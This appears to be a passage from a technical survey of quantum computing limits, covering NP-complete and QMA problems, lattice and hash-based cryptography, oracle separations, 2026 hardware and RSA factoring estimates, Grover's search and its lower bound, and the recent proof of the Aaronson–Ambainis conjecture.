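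The case for a quantum advantage is stronger for simulating physical systems than for factoring. Theorists can recast any quantum computation as the evolution of a suitable physical system, so a fast ordinary algorithm for all such simulations would let ordinary computers quickly solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring.

One proposed use of quantum computers is studying FeMoco, a cluster of atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks estimates of the computing resources needed to simulate FeMoco alongside those needed to break RSA. Such simulations often require a good starting state, which can itself be hard to prepare.

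### NP-complete problems and counting

Grover's algorithm can search the 2ⁿ assignments to a 3-SAT formula in about 2^(n/2) steps. For very large formulas, an algorithm on an ordinary computer is now faster. According to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026), the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis take 2^(cn/√log n) steps, for some constant c, when the number of clauses is proportional to n. These algorithms read the clauses instead of only testing assignments, so they don't conflict with the lower bound on lookups. They are useless in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

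Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent of a square table of numbers is as hard as this counting problem, even if every entry is 0 or 1. The permanent is the sum of all the products formed by choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, looks almost the same but has fast algorithms. The lower bounds proved so far for computing the permanent, including one from 2026, are far below exponential.

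Permanents also occur in physics. When identical photons pass through a network of partial mirrors, the amplitude of each outcome is proportional to a permanent. Running this experiment doesn't compute permanents efficiently, because each run shows only one outcome, and a typical outcome is so unlikely that estimating its probability takes exponentially many runs.

Just producing outcomes with the right probabilities still seems hard for ordinary computers. Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed this task, BosonSampling, to demonstrate a quantum advantage. Their argument relied partly on a conjecture that the permanent of a random table is rarely very close to zero. In 2026, 16 years later, Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung announced a proof of the conjecture, as Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*.

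### Ground states and games

Some problems in physics are probably hard for quantum computers too. They belong to QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. When the answer to a QMA problem is yes, there is a quantum state that a quantum computer can check as a certificate in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Reveal the Power of ‘Quantum Proofs’* (2026) gives the example of determining whether a material is magnetic. A quantum computer could check this if it had a copy of the material's quantum state, but the question is hard without one.

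The standard QMA-complete problem is the local Hamiltonian problem. An instance describes n qubits whose total energy is a sum of terms, each involving only a few qubits, and gives two energy thresholds that are not too close together. The task is to decide whether the lowest possible energy, called the ground-state energy, is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, given that one of these is true.

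3-SAT is a special case of estimating a quantum system's ground-state energy. Each clause, such as (x or y or z), becomes a term that adds one unit of energy if the clause is false, so the ground-state energy is zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Alexei Kitaev proved in 1999 that the general problem is QMA-complete. He designed systems whose ground state records every step of a quantum computation, and in which records containing a wrong step have higher energy. The problem remains QMA-complete even if the qubits lie on a flat grid and only neighbours interact.

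Real materials don't always reach their ground states, so a quantum computer can simulate physics efficiently without being able to find every ground state efficiently. Glass can stay disordered for an extremely long time instead of becoming a crystal, and a quantum simulation of its cooling would get stuck in the same way. Many molecules may still be manageable, since QMA-completeness concerns the hardest instances and chemists can often prepare a state close to the ground state.

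PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as these. One example is working out who wins from a given position in Hex, played on a board of any size. Each player in Hex tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The game ends by the time the board is full, so a program can explore every line of play using polynomial memory. Generalised chess has no such limit on the length of a game. For a game of n moves with two choices at each move, the best ordinary algorithms that treat the final positions as a black box need about 2^(0.75n) steps, while known quantum algorithms need about 2^(n/2).

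### Lattices and hash functions

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist attacks by quantum ones. Much of it relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basic arrows. Finding the other point nearest to the starting point is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows how to do it efficiently in hundreds of dimensions when the basic arrows are long and nearly parallel.

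The evidence that lattice problems are hard is weaker than the evidence for NP-complete problems. The approximate versions used in cryptography are probably not NP-complete, so the failure to find fast algorithms for thousands of NP-complete problems isn't evidence that these are hard. Some also have a structure related to the one Shor's algorithm uses. Oded Regev showed in the early 2000s that they reduce to finding a hidden spacing among moves that include reflections as well as shifts, like the symmetries of a polygon. The order of these moves matters. A Fourier transform still produces information about the spacing, but nobody knows how to extract it in polynomial time.

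In August 2026 Daniel Simon, who created an early quantum algorithm for finding hidden patterns, posted a draft in which he claimed to solve this problem in polynomial time. According to PostQuantum's *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry replied with a theorem that rules out the draft's approach, and they knew of no good way around it. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the theorem still holds.

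Most practical lattice schemes use module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that allows shorter keys. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that its AI discovered and that exploits this structure. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the algorithm takes n^(c log n) steps, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

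The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with this algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Earlier attacks need far fewer, though they are also impractical. More secure versions of the standards use more components but keep n at 256, and the number of operations the algorithm needs rises steeply with the number of components.

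Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But the company said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Information Age, *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*). Aaronson (2026) expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices and accept their longer keys (*Now It Can Be Told*).

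Hash functions provide another basis for post-quantum cryptography. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of n bits, and a collision is a pair of inputs with the same output. An ordinary computer finds a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts. In 1998, Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp published a quantum algorithm that needs about 2^(n/3), and Aaronson and Yaoyun Shi later proved that no quantum algorithm can do better in the query model. The function in Shor's algorithm also has collisions, but they are all separated by multiples of r, which allows interference to reveal r. The collisions of a good hash function have no common spacing for interference to reveal.

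| Problem | Best known quantum cost | Evidence that it is hard for quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring an n-bit number | About n³ | None, since Shor's algorithm is fast |
| 3-SAT with n variables and a proportional number of clauses | 2^(cn/√log n), by an ordinary algorithm | Proof in the query model, and failed attempts on thousands of equivalent problems |
| Counting satisfying assignments of the same formulas | 2^(cn/√log n), by an ordinary algorithm | At least as hard as 3-SAT |
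| Ground-state energy of n qubits | About 2^(n/2) | Includes 3-SAT as a special case |
| Games with n moves and two choices each | About 2^(n/2) | Proof in the query model, and a fast algorithm would also solve the three problems above |
| Shortest vector in an unstructured lattice of dimension n | About 2^(0.26n), by a heuristic estimate | Failed attempts |
| Module lattices with a fixed number of components of size n | n^(c log n) | Failed attempts to reach polynomial time |
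| Collisions in an n-bit hash function | About 2^(n/3) | Proof in the query model |

### What oracle separations show

Nobody has proved that any problem in the table takes a quantum computer more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also show that P is smaller than PSPACE. Theorists instead compare complexity classes by giving their machines access to an oracle, a black box that answers questions of a certain kind in one step. If machines of one class can solve a problem about the oracle and machines of another class can't, the oracle separates the two classes.

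An oracle separation rules out any general method for turning machines of the stronger kind into machines of the weaker kind that would still work with a black box attached. A fast algorithm would have to exploit the details of the actual problem. But the separation doesn't prove that the classes differ when there is no oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. An oracle can also separate classes that are equal without it. Theorists had already found an oracle that separates PSPACE from IP, the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time checker can verify by questioning an all-powerful but untrusted prover, when the two classes were proved equal.

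The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by allowing more layers in a question. In an NP problem, the question is whether some certificate passes a check. In a problem higher up, it might be whether White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move that wins. Each problem in the hierarchy has a fixed number of layers. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy equals P.

In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal found an oracle relative to which BQP contains a problem outside the polynomial hierarchy. The oracle holds two long lists of plus and minus ones. The problem is to decide whether the lists are random and independent or one is correlated with the Fourier transform of the other. A quantum computer needs only a few lookups, because it can apply the transform to a superposition of all positions.

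To show that the hierarchy can't solve this problem, Raz and Tal used the fact that its machines correspond to circuits with a fixed number of layers. Such circuits are poor at detecting weak correlations between pairs of entries. They built the correlated lists from many tiny random steps, so that only these pairwise correlations matter at each step. They then proved that the circuits' advantage over guessing stays tiny when summed over all the steps.

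The result suggests that quantum computers would keep some advantage even if P equalled NP. Relative to an oracle, NP also contains problems that quantum computers can't solve efficiently. One is unstructured search, which takes them exponentially many lookups.

A more recent separation concerns whether quantum certificates are more powerful than written ones. QCMA is the class of problems with written certificates that a quantum computer can check, and QMA allows quantum states as certificates. In 2006 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg separated the two classes using an oracle that was itself a quantum operation. In November 2025 John Bostanci, Jonas Haferkamp, Chinmay Nirkhe and Mark Zhandry posted a proof that separates them using an ordinary oracle, and the paper won a best-paper award at the Symposium on Theory of Computing in June 2026.

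Their problem involves two ways of measuring a quantum state. Quanta Magazine compares the possible outcomes to the shadows an object casts when lit from two angles. Given two shadows, the task is to decide whether a single state could have produced both. Such a state is a quantum certificate, because a quantum computer can check it against each shadow.

Measuring a quantum state can ruin it, but a written certificate, such as a recipe for making the state, could be used repeatedly to make fresh copies. Zhandry showed that someone who knew only part of the shadows could use those copies to guess more of their shape. The team then proved that this guessing task is too hard even with a written certificate, so no such certificate can exist for the original problem. Bostanci, Andrew Huang and Vinod Vaikuntanathan soon found another oracle separation based on a different problem.

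### Quantum hardware in late 2026

The algorithms above assume qubits that work perfectly, but real ones make frequent errors. Error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, so that the machine can detect and repair errors. It works only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold, which Aaronson put at perhaps one unwanted interaction per qubit per hundred clock cycles.

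In October 2026, Quantinuum stored a logical qubit on Helios, its 98-qubit machine, with an error rate of 0.0005% per round of error checking. The rate on Google's Willow chip was 0.0772% in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Quantinuum (2026) found that errors fell by a factor of 12 with each increase in the size of the error-correcting code. The company plans to build a fully error-corrected computer by 2029.

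Storing information is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that a simple operation between two of Helios's logical qubits fails about 7 times in 100,000. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a larger computation on 70 logical qubits, with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, a type of operation that takes especially many resources to protect from errors. In about 15 minutes, it produced samples that leading classical simulation methods couldn't produce in a feasible time.

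Another team used 74 qubits on an IBM machine to simulate a quantum system under a repeating external force. Aaronson wrote in August that whether quantum advantage exists was "no longer a live question", but that its usefulness still was one. The US Department of Energy has set a target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028, according to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*.

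Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a much larger machine, but the estimates have fallen quickly. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Craig Gidney estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could do it in under a week. The newest estimate of physical qubits is in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Londe and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at the French company Alice & Bob. Cat qubits store information in oscillating light and are naturally very resistant to bit flips, the errors that swap 0 and 1.

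| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting qubits |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting qubits |
| Pinnacle design, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting qubits with ten connections each |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits with one bit flip in about 100 years |
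| Cat qubits, faster version | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours | Qubits with one bit flip in about 100 years |

Much of the drop since Gidney's estimate comes from assuming better hardware. Alice & Bob has kept a cat qubit free of bit flips for an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the average time without bit flips were about an hour, the estimate would rise to around 45,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* argues that Pinnacle's connections would be hard to build and that a larger machine with simpler wiring is probably more feasible. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, cite a neutral-atom design that needs only around 10,000 qubits.

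The algorithm has also improved. Gidney's circuit used 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that each take several T gates. Sharma and Lau cut the number of Toffoli gates to 2.55 billion by letting several parts of the calculation share table lookups, but they needed about 400 more logical qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 22 November 2026) used a search guided by language models to get just below a billion with 2,433 logical qubits. That gate count is still about two million times the number of T gates in IBM's experiment.

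### Changes to physics that would make hard problems easy

Aaronson's 2005 survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* covers the kinds of physics that might let a computer solve NP-complete problems efficiently. One possibility is a small change to quantum mechanics. Standard quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a superposition evolves as the sum of its parts, and no operation can make two nearly identical states easier to tell apart. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that a nonlinear theory could remove this restriction. After a quantum computer evaluates a formula across all 2ⁿ assignments, its state is almost the same whether one assignment works or none does. A suitable nonlinear operation could double the difference each round, so that a measurement would reveal it after about n rounds.

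Another possibility is postselection, which means choosing the result of a measurement and keeping only the runs that produce it. A computer could pick a random assignment and postselect on its satisfying the formula, with a very unlikely extra branch to cover formulas that have no solution. Real experimenters can discard unwanted runs only after performing them, which here would take about 2ⁿ attempts. Aaronson proved in 2004 that a quantum computer could also count solutions if it could postselect without performing the discarded runs. Even this power would have a limit, because *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) shows that an ordinary computer can simulate t steps of such a machine using memory that grows roughly as t/√log t.

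A closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that returns to its own past, would also help. Suppose a computer receives an assignment from the future and checks whether it satisfies the formula. If it does, the computer sends the same assignment back in time. If not, it sends back the next one on the list of possible assignments. In a model by the physicist David Deutsch, what the computer sends back must match what it received, so if a satisfying assignment exists, the computer must receive one. Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2008 that, in this model, both ordinary and quantum computers could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time.

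Aaronson suggested treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the rule that no signal travels faster than light. A theory that made these problems easy would then be suspect for that reason alone. Physicists already have other reasons to doubt such theories. For example, experiments have found no sign of nonlinearity in quantum mechanics, and many nonlinear theories would allow signals faster than light. But the principle depends on the unproved assumption that P does not equal NP. If P equals NP, these problems have fast algorithms under known physics.

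## The proved ceiling on quantum search

Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among N in about √N lookups, while an ordinary computer needs N/2 on average. No quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can learn about the items only by looking them up.

### Grover's algorithm as a rotation

Suppose one of the N places in a list is marked, and a lookup checks whether a given place is the marked one. For a 3-SAT formula with n variables and a single solution, the places are the 2ⁿ assignments, and a lookup tests one assignment. The quantum computer starts in an equal superposition of all the places, so each has an amplitude of 1/√N.

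The unmarked places keep equal amplitudes throughout the algorithm, so the amplitude of the marked place and the combined amplitude of the rest describe the whole state. The squares of these two numbers add up to 1, so the state can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with the marked place on the vertical axis and the unmarked places on the horizontal one. At the start, the arrow points just above the horizontal, at an angle θ with sin θ = 1/√N.

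Each round of the algorithm has two steps:

1. Look up every place in superposition and reverse the sign of the marked amplitude. This reflects the arrow in the horizontal axis.
2. Replace each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average amplitude. This reflects the arrow in the line along which it started.

The two lines are θ apart, so the two reflections together rotate the arrow by 2θ. After k rounds the arrow is at an angle of (2k + 1)θ, and a measurement finds the marked place with probability sin²((2k + 1)θ). This probability is highest when the arrow is closest to vertical, which for large N happens after about (π/4)√N rounds.

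The computer can carry out both steps without knowing which place is marked. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) describes how to do the first. The lookup adds its answer to an extra qubit whose amplitudes for 0 and 1 are 1/√2 and −1/√2. A yes answer swaps these amplitudes, which is the same as multiplying both by −1. The second step depends only on the starting state, which is the same for every list.

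With N = 4, sin θ is ½ and θ is 30 degrees, so one round turns the arrow to exactly 90 degrees. All four amplitudes start at ½. If the last place is the marked one, the first step changes its amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. The second step then changes the four amplitudes to 0, 0, 0 and 1. A quantum computer therefore finds the marked place with certainty after one lookup, while an ordinary computer may need three.

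With N = 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, √N is 1,048,576. The first round raises the marked amplitude from about one millionth to three millionths, and the arrow comes closest to vertical after 823,549 rounds. An ordinary computer would need about 550 billion lookups on average. The search must stop at the right time, because after twice as many rounds the arrow is horizontal again and a measurement almost always fails. If m places are marked instead of one, the search takes about (π/4)√(N/m) rounds.

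### Why no quantum algorithm searches faster

Before Grover found his algorithm, Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that every quantum search needs on the order of √N lookups. According to notes from Aaronson's quantum computing course, *Lecture 23, Thurs April 13*, they expected to raise the bound to about N until Grover's algorithm showed this was impossible.

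The proof works for any algorithm that makes T lookups:

1. Run the algorithm on a list with no marked place. At each lookup, the squared amplitudes on the N places add up to 1. Call the squared amplitude on a place its weight. Over the whole run, the algorithm has a total weight of T to spread over N places.
2. The average place receives a weight of T/N, so at least one place receives no more than that. Choose such a place and mark it.
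3. Change the answer for this place in the last lookup only. This reverses the sign of the amplitude there, which moves the final state by at most twice the size of that amplitude.
4. Change the answer in the second-to-last lookup too, then in the one before, and so on back to the first. Each change moves the state by at most twice the amplitude on the marked place at that lookup. The remaining operations can't increase the distance, because quantum operations preserve the distance between states.
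5. Add up the T movements. The squares of the amplitudes sum to at most T/N, and for a given sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when all the amplitudes are equal. Each is then 1/√N, so the final state moves by at most 2T/√N.

The algorithm can detect the marked place reliably only if it ends in a clearly different state from the one it reaches on the empty list. So 2T/√N can't be tiny, which means T must be at least a constant times √N. A thousand lookups in a list of 2⁴⁰ places would move the state by less than 0.002, while completely distinguishable states are √2 apart.

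The proof allows any operations between lookups and any amount of extra memory. Quantum search is faster because each lookup can add about 2/√N to an amplitude, and probability is the square of amplitude. The chance of success after T lookups can therefore grow as T²/N, while an ordinary computer's chance grows only as T/N.

### Larger gaps and collisions

Many questions about a list are more complicated than whether it has a marked place. One example is whether any row of a square table of N bits contains only ones. An ordinary computer must read almost the whole table in the worst case. A quantum computer can answer the question with about √N lookups by running one Grover search over the rows and, inside it, another that looks for a zero in each row. Andris Ambainis invented a new way of proving lower bounds and used it to show that any quantum algorithm for this problem needs about that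 many lookups.

Quantum computers gain at most a polynomial speedup on total functions, which are yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible list. Robert Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that if a quantum computer needs Q lookups, an ordinary one needs at most about Q⁶. The largest gap known at the time was Grover's Q², and more than 15 years passed before Ambainis and colleagues constructed a question with a gap of about Q⁴, according to Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems*. In 2020 Aaronson, Shalev Ben-David, Robin Kothari, Shravas Rao and Avishay Tal lowered the ceiling to Q⁴, matching that gap.

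Their bound relies on the fact that an ordinary algorithm never needs more lookups than the product of two quantities, block sensitivity and degree. The block sensitivity of a question is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping any one group changes the answer. The argument about spreading weight works for groups as well as for single places, so block sensitivity is at most about Q². The degree is the largest number of different bits multiplied together in any term of the polynomial that computes the answer from the bits. Using ideas from Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, Aaronson and his co-authors showed that the degree is also at most about Q².

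The collision problem is to find two matching entries in a list of N entries where each value occurs exactly twice. An ordinary computer needs about √N random lookups, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday. The quantum algorithm of Brassard, Høyer and Tapp looks up N^(1/3) entries and stores them. A Grover search of the rest of the list then finds one of their roughly N^(1/3) partners after about √(N/N^(1/3)) = N^(1/3) more lookups.

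Aaronson proved the first strong lower bound for collisions in 2002, and Yaoyun Shi then raised it to N^(1/3). The proof uses lists in which every entry occurs r times. Averaged over all such lists, the probability that an algorithm with T lookups reports a repeated entry is a polynomial in r of degree at most 2T. This polynomial must rise from nearly 0 at r = 1 to nearly 1 at r = 2 and stay between 0 and 1 at larger values of r that divide N. Only a polynomial of high degree can do that, so T must be large.

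In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2014), Aaronson and Ambainis extended this to every problem whose answer stays the same when someone shuffles the places and renames the entries, provided there are enough possible entries. For these problems, the number of quantum lookups is at least the seventh root of the number an ordinary randomised algorithm needs. André Chailloux later raised this bound to the cube root. Period finding isn't one of these problems, because shuffling would destroy the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm relies on.

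### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Shor's algorithm depends on a promise that the list of remainders repeats, and only a tiny fraction of all lists do. Aaronson and Ambainis suspected that exponential speedups for yes-or-no questions always need a rare promise of this kind. In 2009 they showed that this would follow from a conjecture about polynomials. Turturean (2026) proved the conjecture in November, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

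Each lookup multiplies the algorithm's amplitudes by factors of 1 − 2x, where x is the bit at the place looked up. After T lookups, every amplitude is therefore a polynomial of degree at most T in the input bits. Probabilities are squares of amplitudes, so the probability p that the algorithm answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1.

The theorem applies to any polynomial p of degree d with values between 0 and 1 on all inputs. The influence of a bit is the average, over random inputs, of the squared change in p when that bit flips. If p has variance v over random inputs, some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷. The best earlier bound for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

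Without the limit on the degree, the claim would be false. A majority vote among n people, with n odd, is a counterexample if p is 1 when most vote yes and 0 otherwise. If people vote at random, the outcome is as uncertain as possible, but one person's vote rarely decides it, and every influence tends to zero as n grows. The theorem implies that any polynomial with this behavior must have a high degree, so a quantum algorithm needs many lookups to produce one.

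The theorem lets an ordinary computer imitate the quantum algorithm. The computer looks up the most influential bit, substitutes its value into p, and repeats this with the new polynomial until the polynomial is almost constant. The influences initially total at most 2T, and each lookup reduces the expected total by the influence of the bit it reads, so the process can't go on for long.

Turturean calculates that (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ lookups are enough to estimate p to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This bound is polynomial, but for a quantum algorithm with T = 10 lookups, and with ε and δ both 0.1, it is about 7 × 10³⁴. An ordinary computer would need fewer lookups to read the whole of any list shorter than that.

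*A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) reduced the number of lookups four days after Turturean posted the proof. For a problem defined on a fraction δ of all inputs, its method needs about Q⁶/(εδ)² lookups to be right on all but a fraction ε of those inputs. With the same numbers, that is 10¹⁰ times an unspecified constant.

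### How the proof works

Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, obtained the proof with a research system built around a non-public Anthropic model. The system wrote the first complete version of the proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed the result. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), an exposition by researchers at MIT and Stanford, explains the main ideas.

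The proof relies on fractional certificates. A fractional certificate for a polynomial p at an input x gives each bit a weight of zero or more. For every other input y, the bits where x and y differ must have a total weight of at least the difference between p(x) and p(y). The proof uses the polynomial's degree only through an earlier result by A. Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David, which showed that a polynomial of degree d has a certificate with a total weight of at most about d² at every input.

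The next step turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no question by asking whether p(x) is greater than some threshold t. Dividing the weights at x by the distance between p(x) and t gives a certificate for this question. Inputs close to the threshold have very expensive certificates, so a bound based on the highest cost would be useless. The new inequality uses averages:

largest influence ≥ 4 × A × B

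Here A is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, where inputs whose answer is "no" count as zero. B is the same average, except that the "yes" inputs count as zero instead. For the question "is the first bit 1?", every certificate can cost 1, so A and B are both ½. The inequality then gives 1, which equals the influence of the first bit.

An earlier plan by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang used certificates for only one of the two answers. Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample to it in which n bits are divided into groups of about log n, and the answer is yes if any group contains only ones. The bits of one such group are enough to certify a yes, but every bit's influence is only about (log n)/n. The new inequality still holds for this example because certificates for the no inputs need many more bits.

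The proof of the inequality starts with a yes input x and a no input y. It changes some bits of y to match x, leaving alone the bits with the most weight in y's certificate, to produce another yes input, z. Because y and z have different answers, the changed bits must have a total weight of at least 1, and since each one is light, there must be many of them. The proof can choose z so that, over random pairs x and y, each bit changes with probability at most a quarter of its influence, so changing many bits requires large influences.

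The hardest part is showing that a suitable z exists for every pair at once. The proof starts with pairs that differ on every bit, where the goal is to find a permutation of the yes inputs that sends each x to its z. It combines all the permutations in a determinant, a signed sum with one term for each permutation. The exponents in a term give the number of times z fails to match y on each bit, and many terms cancel.

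A second determinant includes only the permutations that leave the heavy bits of y unchanged. Blanc and colleagues show that both determinants have the same minimal terms, those that no other term matches or beats on every bit. These terms all stay within the limits set by the influences, so at least one permutation meets both requirements. Turturean lists finding such a permutation without determinants as an open problem.

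### What a limit on lookups leaves open

| Problem | Ordinary lookups | Quantum lookups |
|---|---|---|
| One marked place among N | About N/2 on average | About (π/4)√N |
| Collision among N places, with each entry occurring twice | About N^(1/2) | About N^(1/3) |
| Yes-or-no question defined on every list | At most about Q⁴ | Q |
| Yes-or-no question defined on a fixed fraction of lists, solved on most of them | At most about Q⁶ | Q |
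| Period of a repeating list | Exponential in the length of the numbers | Polynomial in the length of the numbers |

After Turturean's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup most researchers already doubted. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose list is periodic, or simulations of physics, which generally don't involve looking things up in a list. It also covers only yes-or-no questions, and in 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem about random data that a quantum computer solves with polynomially many lookups, while an ordinary one needs exponentially many.

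The theorem also doesn't limit running time. Working out which bit has the most influence could take an ordinary computer exponentially many steps, even though it requires no lookups. Blanc and colleagues point out that, given the theorem, any proof that quantum computers are superpolynomially faster on most inputs with access to random data would also prove an advantage without that access, at least for problems that come with a promise.

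The theorem of Bennett and colleagues does not rule out faster quantum algorithms for NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT if those algorithms read the formula. A proof that 3-SAT takes a quantum computer more than polynomial time would also prove that P and NP differ.

An algorithm that uses the structure of the formula can beat a Grover search over all assignments. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm for 3-SAT starts from a random assignment, repeatedly picks a clause that fails, and flips one of its variables. If a formula with n variables has a solution, a short run finds one with a probability of roughly (3/4)ⁿ. Applying Grover's method to the random choices reduces the number of runs to about (4/3)^(n/2). For n = 100, that is about 1.8 million runs, compared with about 10¹⁵ steps for a Grover search over all assignments. On far larger formulas, the subexponential algorithms of 2026 are faster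 than both.

### When a quadratic gain pays off

Grover's algorithm needs fewer lookups than an ordinary search, but each lookup takes much longer because an error-corrected machine checks its qubits many times during every logical operation. In Gidney's 2025 factoring design, the machine would perform about one Toffoli gate every 93 microseconds.

Suppose that testing one candidate takes a quantum computer 1,000 Toffoli gates in a row, or about 0.1 seconds, and that an ordinary processor can do the same test in a microsecond. To search N candidates, the quantum computer needs about (π/4)√N tests and the ordinary processor up to N. The two finish together when N is about 6 billion, after 1.7 hours. But an ordinary search is easy to divide among many processors. If a million of them share the work, the two sides finish together only when the search takes about 195 years.

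Splitting the search among more quantum computers gives a less than proportional speedup. If a million of them each search a millionth of the list, each needs a thousandth as many rounds as one computer searching the whole list, so the search is only a thousand times faster.

In 2021 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google compared running times in a similar way for several optimisation methods. They concluded that quadratic speedups would give no advantage on early error-corrected machines, even if logical gates were more than ten times faster, but that fourth-power speedups looked much more practical. In the example above, a fourth-power speedup would break even with the million processors in about eight minutes, ignoring constant factors.

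Most recent progress in factoring designs has reduced the number of qubits, often by accepting longer running times. This tradeoff is good for Shor's algorithm but bad for Grover's, because Grover's break-even time grows with the square of the time per lookup. The faster cat-qubit design would run roughly 100 times faster than Gidney's. If lookups also became 100 times faster, the break-even time in the example would fall from 195 years to about a week.

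Even a fast quantum computer would struggle with the largest searches. Claude Shannon estimated that chess has 10⁴³ possible positions. The notes from Aaronson's course suggest that solving chess "might just be doable" if a quantum computer cut the search to about 10²¹·⁵ steps. At a million steps per second, that would take 100 million years.

### Decoded quantum interferometry

In 2024, Stephen Jordan, Noah Shutty, Mary Wootters and colleagues introduced decoded quantum interferometry, the main attempt to get a larger speedup on optimisation problems than Grover's algorithm gives. It looks for good solutions instead of perfect ones and exploits algebraic structure in the problem.

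Jordan and colleagues' main example uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a prime p, as hours do on a clock. For each of the p − 1 nonzero inputs, the problem allows about half of the possible outputs. The task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that gives an allowed output for as many inputs as possible. An ordinary computer can choose a polynomial that gives allowed outputs for any n inputs, and about half of the remaining outputs will be allowed by chance. If n is a tenth of p, this method succeeds on about 55% of the inputs. Decoded quantum interferometry succeeds on about 72%, and when Jordan and colleagues published it, they knew of no ordinary algorithm that could match this in polynomial time.

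The algorithm aims for a superposition in which polynomials that satisfy more constraints have larger amplitudes. Preparing that state directly would be hard, so the computer prepares its Fourier transform:

1. Create a superposition of error patterns, each of which changes only a limited number of positions in a long string.
2. Compute a short summary of each pattern, like the one a disc player uses to repair scratched data.
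3. Work out the error pattern from its summary and use the result to erase the pattern from memory. Otherwise the leftover information would prevent interference.
4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to the summaries and measure. The result is probably a polynomial that satisfies many constraints.

The third step is a decoding problem, and the solution's quality depends on how many errors the computer can correct. In this example the summaries belong to Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers have been able to decode quickly for decades. Yamakawa and Zhandry's algorithm also combines a Fourier transform with decoding.

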